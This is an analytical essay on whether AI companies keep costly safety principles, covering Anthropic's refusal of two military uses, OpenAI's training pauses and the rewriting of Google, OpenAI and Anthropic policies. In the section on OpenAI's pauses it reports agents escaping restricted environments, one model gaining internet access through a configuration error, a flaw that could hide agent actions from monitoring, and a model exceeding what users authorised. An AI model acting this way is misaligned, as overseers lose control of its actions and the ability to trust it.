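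GPT-4o received a medium rating, which the rule allowed, so OpenAI never had to choose between a failed test and its launch date. The conflict was over how long to test, and OpenAI put the launch date first. Staff expected the model to pass, so the party invitations, although they look bad, do not show what managers would have done if it had failed. OpenAI did not publish the scorecard until August, almost three months after the launch.

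### Launch procedures since 2024

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of its board in May 2024, less than ten days after disbanding the Superalignment team. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating the company's safeguards. In September OpenAI said the committee would have authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic's October 2024 policy made the company's chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" jointly responsible for judging whether a model's safeguards were adequate.

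It is less clear that testers got more time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate models, compared with months for earlier testers. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation may speed up some tests, but outside experts looking for unexpected dangers would still need time to think.

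In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety work into its research division, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, who leads research, told employees that safety work would have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions, The Next Web reported. The company also split up its preparedness team, which had run the disputed GPT-4o tests, and called the change streamlining. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts the team as the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart, after Superalignment and a team on readiness for artificial general intelligence.

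Chen's argument has some support from the ethics staff who said that early involvement worked better than a review just before launch. The same interviews also show that repeated reorganisations scatter expertise and leave people unsure who is responsible for a test. Working closely with developers may help safety staff change a design, but it can make them less willing to stop a launch that their own managers want. OpenAI can still delay a product, as it did with its Astra model in August 2026 over fears that hackers could use it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But with safety staff now inside the research division, the board committee's power to delay a release matters more, because the committee's members do not work for the people building the model.

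## AI decisions in which keeping a principle was costly

In a few cases, developers went further than OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They withheld a model, stopped training one or refused a customer, and most cited a principle at the time. Their losses ranged from almost nothing to a government contract and, by one company's own estimate, billions of dollars in revenue.

### GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Its charter, from the year before, had said that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the largest in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

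OpenAI lost little by waiting. It had no product to sell, and the restriction brought it a lot of press attention, which some critics suspected it wanted. By late August two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI was withholding a model much like one that anyone could download.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but says it led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing models step by step and learning from the results. The lack of harm doesn't show that it was wrong to check first. Recombinant DNA also proved less dangerous than people had feared in 1974. OpenAI now makes its money by releasing models, so the lesson it drew from GPT-2 is also convenient for it.

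Anthropic followed a more exact rule when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Under its policy, if it could not show that a model was below the danger threshold for stronger safeguards, it had to treat the model as being above it. In a trial reported in the model's system card, people who used Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights.

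This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to launch without the safeguards. The safeguards cost money. In tests by Anthropic researchers, an early version of the filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model.

Anthropic had spent months preparing, so it never had to hold Opus 4 back. Eight days before the launch, it also narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by some employees who worked with the systems holding the model's weights. Anthropic therefore kept its rule partly by making it easier to follow. It still applied the part of the rule that required stronger safeguards when the danger was uncertain. That part probably changed the decision, since a company that waited for proof of danger could have launched with the old safeguards.

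### The two uses Anthropic refused

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024 and in July 2025 awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of their correspondence is public because their later dispute went to court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

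In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

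Amodei refused in public the day before the deadline. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives different reasons for the two limits. He calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objects to autonomous weapons mostly because he thinks current models are too unreliable. He accepts that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence and says Anthropic offered to help make them reliable.

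The limit on surveillance is therefore close to a filter in Nozick's sense, while the limit on weapons is a judgment about technology that could change with a better model. Neither limit ruled out most military work. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

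Officials objected mainly to a company setting the limits at all. President Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The insults in both posts obscured a serious argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but Amodei was not elected. If every supplier set its own limits, commanders would have to keep track of each company's restrictions.

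Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to a limit.

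Anthropic replied that the department was free to choose another supplier, and offered to help it switch. The government could then do anything lawful with another company's model, so it is hard to call the refusal a veto. That reply is good as long as other suppliers exist, and Hegseth himself said there were many. It is less convincing about who should regulate surveillance. Amodei said the law had not caught up with AI, and a contract with one company is a poor substitute for an act of Congress.

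### The designation and the courts

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes. The next morning Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

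Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them in public, and that the statute in her case, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover Anthropic's conduct.

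In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation in April, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this second statute is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered its motives irrelevant.

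Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

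The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin stressed that after delivery the company could not change a model or see how the department used it, so the two limits existed only in the contract. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic could train its restrictions into a model before delivery, and accepted the department's fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". Both descriptions can be true, but the appeals court's reading gives the military stronger grounds for excluding a model when its developer has built a principle into it more reliably.

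The case was still open in late November 2026. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

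### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the California court that the full restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute. These are the company's own figures, and large losses helped its case in the lawsuit. Lin's March injunction also limited the damage. The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in November when it listed its shares on Nasdaq, according to Adevărul.

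But Amodei could not have known in February that a judge would step in or that investors would be so keen. Judged by what he knew then, this is a clear conflict case, because he faced losing a large customer and receiving a designation that, by his account, the government had never applied to an American company.

The refusal may also have been good for business. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, and staff and customers who believed that might have left if it had given in. CNBC reported that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days. Still, a company that only wanted publicity could have found a safer way to get it. Amodei also made the same objections in private emails to Michael, in an exchange that began in December, before the press covered the dispute, so he probably didn't invent the principle afterwards to justify a failed negotiation.

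Anthropic's record on wording is mixed. It gave up most of its restrictions in negotiations and, if Michael is right, was willing to discuss exceptions to one of the two that remained. It kept those two under severe pressure. But on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, a new version of its safety policy took effect that dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The refusal is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic treats those two limits, but much weaker evidence of how it treats its principles in general.

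Anthropic, like Oppenheimer, objected and was penalized. The courts disagree about why. If Lin is right that officials were punishing public criticism, Anthropic might have kept its limits with a lighter penalty by staying quiet. The appeals court concluded that the department excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, which would mean that Anthropic lost the work because it kept its principle.

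### What other developers signed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, against using AI for high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published allowed "all lawful purposes" and tied the limits largely to existing law and department policy. OpenAI also relied on technical controls, such as running its models only on cloud servers. A few days later, after criticism, it added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal, told his staff that the agreed safety measures were "safety theater".

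xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, Axios reported. According to The Information, Google signed a similar agreement in April. It said that Google's models should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave the company no right to veto lawful operations.

Downs and colleagues suggested judging a promise by what its maker would have done without it. These contracts are the closest we have to that baseline. Several rivals faced the same demand and found wording they could sign, so Anthropic probably could have too if it had cared less about the two limits. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Google signed after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

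### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models in 2026, both times after its AI agents escaped their restricted environments. Heath reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI described this as a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

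In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Both pauses have ended. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened its monitoring, and decided for itself that the repairs were good enough.

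On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's frontier safety framework requires safeguards for models with "Critical" capabilities during development as well as before release, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level in hacking ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The pause fits the framework well. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold.

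The two training pauses match the framework less closely. Under the framework, a halt depends on what a model is able to do, but OpenAI stopped training after incidents that showed what its agents had done. In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI attributes the September pause to the escape and the repairs rather than to a clause in its framework. The pauses are consistent with Altman's promise in April to err "on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty", but a pause of two days or six months would have been too.

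Self-interest could have led to the same decisions. A company whose agents enter other organisations' systems risks lawsuits, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, and the July incident had already drawn wide press coverage. Even a developer with no safety principles would have wanted to fix the security weaknesses. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, which matters in a close race but is not a great sacrifice. The incidents probably determined when OpenAI stopped, and the framework and the publicity made it harder to continue as before.

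The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the same model, is harder to explain as a repair. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorised it to do. If that account is right, a test result stopped a planned launch, which never happened with GPT-4o.

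The framework probably did not require this, because its thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, not whether a model stays within its instructions. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its authority, and OpenAI was already rolling out the earlier Astra model. The report appeared days after news of the September pause and a day before OpenAI signed the White House Accord, which includes a promise about unintended access to other systems. OpenAI has not published its deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors mattered. The reports of the October restart give no new release date.

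The table applies the four tests to each case.

| Case | Did the principle conflict with the company's interest? | Did people raise it before the decision? | Did the wording survive? | Did a breach bring a sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Barely; OpenAI had no product to sell and gained publicity | Yes, in the 2018 charter, though only in general terms | OpenAI later called the worry misplaced and adopted iterative deployment | No breach |
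| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Somewhat; the filters cost money but did not stop the launch | Yes, in a written rule for doubtful cases | The rule survived; Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days earlier | No breach |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department, 2026 | Strongly, judged by the threats known in February | Yes, in private emails from December | Two limits survived; Anthropic gave up most of the others | No breach; the government penalised the company that refused |
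| OpenAI's August pause | Somewhat; it lost training time but also faced legal and security risks | A relevant rule existed; its part in the decision is unclear | Too general to test, apart from the rule on Critical models | No known sanction tied to the framework |
| OpenAI's September pause | Somewhat; it lost 11 days | The same rule existed; OpenAI's explanation centred on the incident | As in August | No known sanction tied to the framework |
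| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Probably; it gave up an October launch but had another model to sell | Unknown; press reports cite internal tests | No published rule clearly applied | No breach |

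## How companies rewrite principles that begin to cost them

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic kept two limits on military use at great risk to its business, but it also dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It changed the text rather than break the promise. Most companies can amend their principles whenever they like, so they may remove a principle that starts to hurt them before anyone can catch them violating it.

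### Why a revisable promise is weak

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. The best plan to announce today may not be the best one to carry out later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in 1977. A government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, the government does better by protecting them. People foresee this and build anyway.

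A company can go back on a safety promise without being weak-willed. Time inconsistency requires only a change in circumstances, not the bowed discount curves that Nozick used to explain temptation, in which preferences reverse as a reward gets close. The company gets much of the promise's benefit early, while it is hiring staff and reassuring regulators. The promise works against it later, if a model fails a test when a rival is about to launch.

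Suppose a company has promised to delay any model that fails a safety test, and one has just failed. The company would lose 10 units by delaying the model and 15, through damage to its reputation, by openly breaking the promise. If it can't change the promise, it delays, because it loses less that way. But if it can first amend the promise in a blog post about lessons learned, and lose only 4 units by doing so, it makes the change, launches the model and loses 6 fewer units than if it had delayed. Outsiders who look for breaches find none, whether the company delays the model or amends the promise.

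In this example, raising the penalty for openly breaking the principle from 15 to 50 doesn't change the company's decision, because it would not have broken the principle openly even at 15. Critics would have to raise the penalty for rewriting the principle to more than 10.

Being able to revise promises easily also affects which ones companies make. Suppose announcing a promise is worth 6 to a company, and a conflict may arise later. A company with a fixed text loses 10 if the conflict arises, so it makes the promise only if it puts the chance of that below 60%. A company that can rewrite the text loses at most 4, so it makes the promise whatever the odds. Customers then learn very little from its promise, and as they realize this, announcing it will be worth less than 6. To be believed, a careful company needs a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes abandoning the promise or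 makes it impossible.

If the text is fixed and researchers discover that the failed test measured nothing dangerous, the company still loses 10 from the delay and nobody is safer. Ideally, rewriting would be easy for a company that had learned something and hard for one that only wanted to escape its commitment.

### Google and weapons

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. After the work became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and promise that Google would never build warfare technology, and some resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose principal purpose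 was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

Google gave up little by making this commitment at the time, because Maven was a small contract and the protest had made it hard to continue. That October the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, but it also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been the deciding reason.

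On 4 February 2025 Google removed its whole list of AI uses it had ruled out. Its new principles include human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but rule out no particular use. In a blog post explaining the new approach, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together, including on national security. Human Rights Watch replied that the change showed why voluntary principles cannot replace law.

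Hassabis and Manyika based their case on what democracies, if not Google itself, would lose if the company kept out of AI weapons. They did not claim that these weapons had become safer or that Google had misjudged the harm in 2018. A defender could say that the war in Ukraine and China's progress in AI had given reasonable people new grounds for helping a democracy arm itself. This is a serious argument, but the two executives made it only in general terms and did not say which military uses they now thought acceptable.

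Rewriting principles had probably become less risky too. In 2018, a company that reversed its position on weapons would have faced a revolt by engineers it could not easily replace. In April 2024, Google fired more than two dozen employees after protests against a cloud contract with Israel, and its 2025 change to its principles drew criticism but no comparable revolt.

It is hard to say whether the 2018 list would have prevented the classified agreement that Google reportedly signed in April 2026. Google's lawyers could have argued that the list permitted it, because the principal purpose of a general-purpose model is not to injure people. Once the list was removed, they did not have to make that argument in public.

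### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 promised that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger for the promise.

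The promise was meant to avoid a late race in which nobody had time for safety. In 2018 OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with no product, so it had little to lose by making the promise. By 2026 it had investors, and hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. Helping a rival to finish first could have meant giving up much of what it had built. OpenAI would also have had to judge whether a competitor such as Anthropic was safety-conscious, and it had an obvious interest in deciding that the competitor was not.

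Altman left the charter's promise out of the principles he published in April 2026. The nearest replacement is a statement that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The new wording doesn't specify what would trigger this collaboration, and a company can collaborate with its rivals while still competing with them. One advantage of the new wording is that, unlike the charter's promise, it isn't limited to cases in which another project is ahead.

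Altman also pledged that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. He explained why the company had stopped worrying about GPT-2, but not why the new principles omitted the promise to assist a rival. The charter reportedly stayed on OpenAI's website, so the company could say it had never withdrawn the promise. That answer would be fair if the company also said the promise still held. Otherwise, supporters can cite the charter while managers work from the newer list, and outsiders cannot tell which one OpenAI would follow if a rival came close to building AGI.

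### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic gave far more reasons for its change than Google or OpenAI did. Since September 2023 its safety framework has been the Responsible Scaling Policy, which at first matched dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 covers misuse and theft by attackers who lack a government's resources. The March 2025 edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from that May, specified that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and Anthropic did not yet have that security, it would "pause training" until it did.

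A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, trace how this exception widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it also covered an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards.

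Anthropic had already changed other parts of the policy that proved awkward. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The company disclosed the lapse itself and said, plausibly, that a longer interval would avoid rushed tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Less than two months later, after also narrowing the security standard, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had a technical reason for each change, but each also relaxed a requirement that it had just missed or might soon have struggled to meet.

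Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It committed to maintaining some safeguards whatever its rivals did, including its existing ASL-3 protections. It presented others as recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone. Security strong enough to stop theft by governments became one of these recommendations.

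Anthropic also added two kinds of publication. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals. Anthropic grades its own progress towards them but does not treat them as hard commitments.

### The case for the change

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence alarming enough to make other companies and governments act, and this mostly had not happened. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the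 tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that more powerful models were available before they ended. Meanwhile, American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's central argument, made in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

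Anthropic also doubted that it could reach the higher levels of protection alone. RAND, a research institute, had described its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

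The old policy also gave Anthropic a perverse incentive. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model over a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason to conclude that the model fell short. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to show that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing unintended goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold.

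These are substantial reasons, but the collective-action problem was not new. Anthropic had written an escape clause for a version of it in 2023 and broadened the clause in 2024. Even in July 2026, it said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others kept going, had "not yet arisen". So the company changed the policy before the pause commitment had put it at a disadvantage. This was more honest than waiting until launch week, because people who relied on the promise learned earlier that they should not. It was also the easiest time to change the policy, since no particular model was at stake.

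### What critics had understood

Many objections concerned what Anthropic had led people to believe. The 2023 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called its terms "commitments". One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied to resist the Sirens. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally and had discussed escape clauses in his own writing on such promises.

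A promise commits a company to some degree even if the company can change it at any time. Abandoning the revisable promise in the worked example carries a penalty of 4, and Anthropic did lose some people's trust. Some critics therefore went too far when they argued that such a promise is no commitment at all. But Anthropic's promise was revisable, and employees who said that the policy tied the company to the mast were describing a fixed one.

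Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but later reached a mixed verdict. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a company that admits the danger in a published report and releases the model anyway will attract less scrutiny than one that breaks a promise to pause. They also fear that other developers will weaken their promises without publishing anything like the new reports. However, they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

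Given that doubt, Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic: pause when necessary and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the third because using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot.

But Anthropic had other choices, and Williams and Freund suggest some. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or required its board to approve any model above a set capability. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation.

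### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic had amended the policy four more times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect. Some of these changes made it stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, can now request outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also disclose each passage it removes from the public version. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it made this change because of its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

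The current policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has or will soon have a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk. Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and their safety is uncertain, which will probably be true much of the time. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

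The Roadmap's goals are looser promises, but some have deadlines. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its own biological-weapons filters as the outsiders it pays to do so. On 19 October 2026, it announced that it had met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success, so Williams and Freund's complaint that it is "grading its own homework" applies. Still, a company that wanted only to escape its duties would have had little reason to set such a specific target.

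The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to word. In version 3.0, Anthropic set it at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April it explained that this meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a steady or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Both times, Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to satisfy. But the threshold is easy to reach in another respect, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not observe one.

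Small differences in wording mattered because the measurements were close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the latest clarification, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

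On 9 November Anthropic said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced in an amended share prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required at least enough security to stop theft by governments. If Anthropic lacked that security, it would have had to stop, use the escape clause or break its word. Under the current policy it does not have to stop, but it must pursue several projects and report on them, subject to outside review. One project is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The old rule might not have applied yet,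 though, because it depended on the abilities of an actual model rather than a forecast.

The November announcement supports Anthropic's point about perverse incentives. Less than nine months after crossing the threshold stopped carrying the threat of a pause, the company declared that it had crossed it, partly on the basis of a forecast. A sceptic can use the same dates to argue that Anthropic removed the threat shortly before it would have had to face it. Both may be right, since a company can report danger more readily when the consequences of reporting it are less severe.

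The remaining safeguards still have a downside for Anthropic, which warns in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

### Telling learning from evasion

The table compares the three revisions.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old text | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards, subject to an escape clause |
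| New text | Human oversight and respect for international law and human rights | Expected periods of collaboration with other AGI efforts | Modest unilateral commitments, industry-wide recommendations, Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| Timing | February 2025, about seven years after the Maven protest | April 2026, when OpenAI had far more to lose than in 2018 | February 2026, less than nine months before Anthropic declared a major threshold met |
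| Stated reason | Global competition, in which democracies should lead | None for the omission | Collective action, ambiguous tests, slow regulation and safeguards that one company cannot achieve |
| Main criticism | Voluntary principles cannot replace law | OpenAI promised to explain changes but did not explain this one | Staff had described the policy as binding, and rivals may weaken theirs |

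A revision reflects learning if the company has found out something that would have changed the original promise. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules as the feared hazards failed to appear and scientists learned that the danger was smaller than they had thought. None of the three companies said that the danger its promise addressed had turned out to be smaller. Anthropic came closest to saying the opposite when it said it could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk from its models was low.

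A company can also learn that a promise does not work. Anthropic was right to drop its promise if pausing alone would only give a careless rival the lead, and its experience with ambiguous tests and slow governments is evidence on that question. Google's explanation contains much less such evidence, and its change looks more like evasion. Without a stated reason, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI's omission reflects a lesson learned or evasion.

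A notice period would leave companies with less to gain from loosening a rule to evade it. A company could tighten a rule at once but would have to announce any loosening 90 days before it took effect. A company with a failed test and a launch planned for the next week would then gain little by rewriting the rule, because it would still have to delay the launch until the notice period ended. A company that wanted to change a rule because of something it had learned over several years could usually wait another three months.

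Anthropic has slightly loosened its rule on advance notice. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it had to publish a new text before any change took effect, while under version 3.4 it may publish on the same day. It announced version 3.0 on the day the new text took effect. With 90 days' notice, the old promise would have lasted until 25 May. A company bound by such a notice period might need to respond quickly to a real change in the threat, so it would need some way to get an exception.

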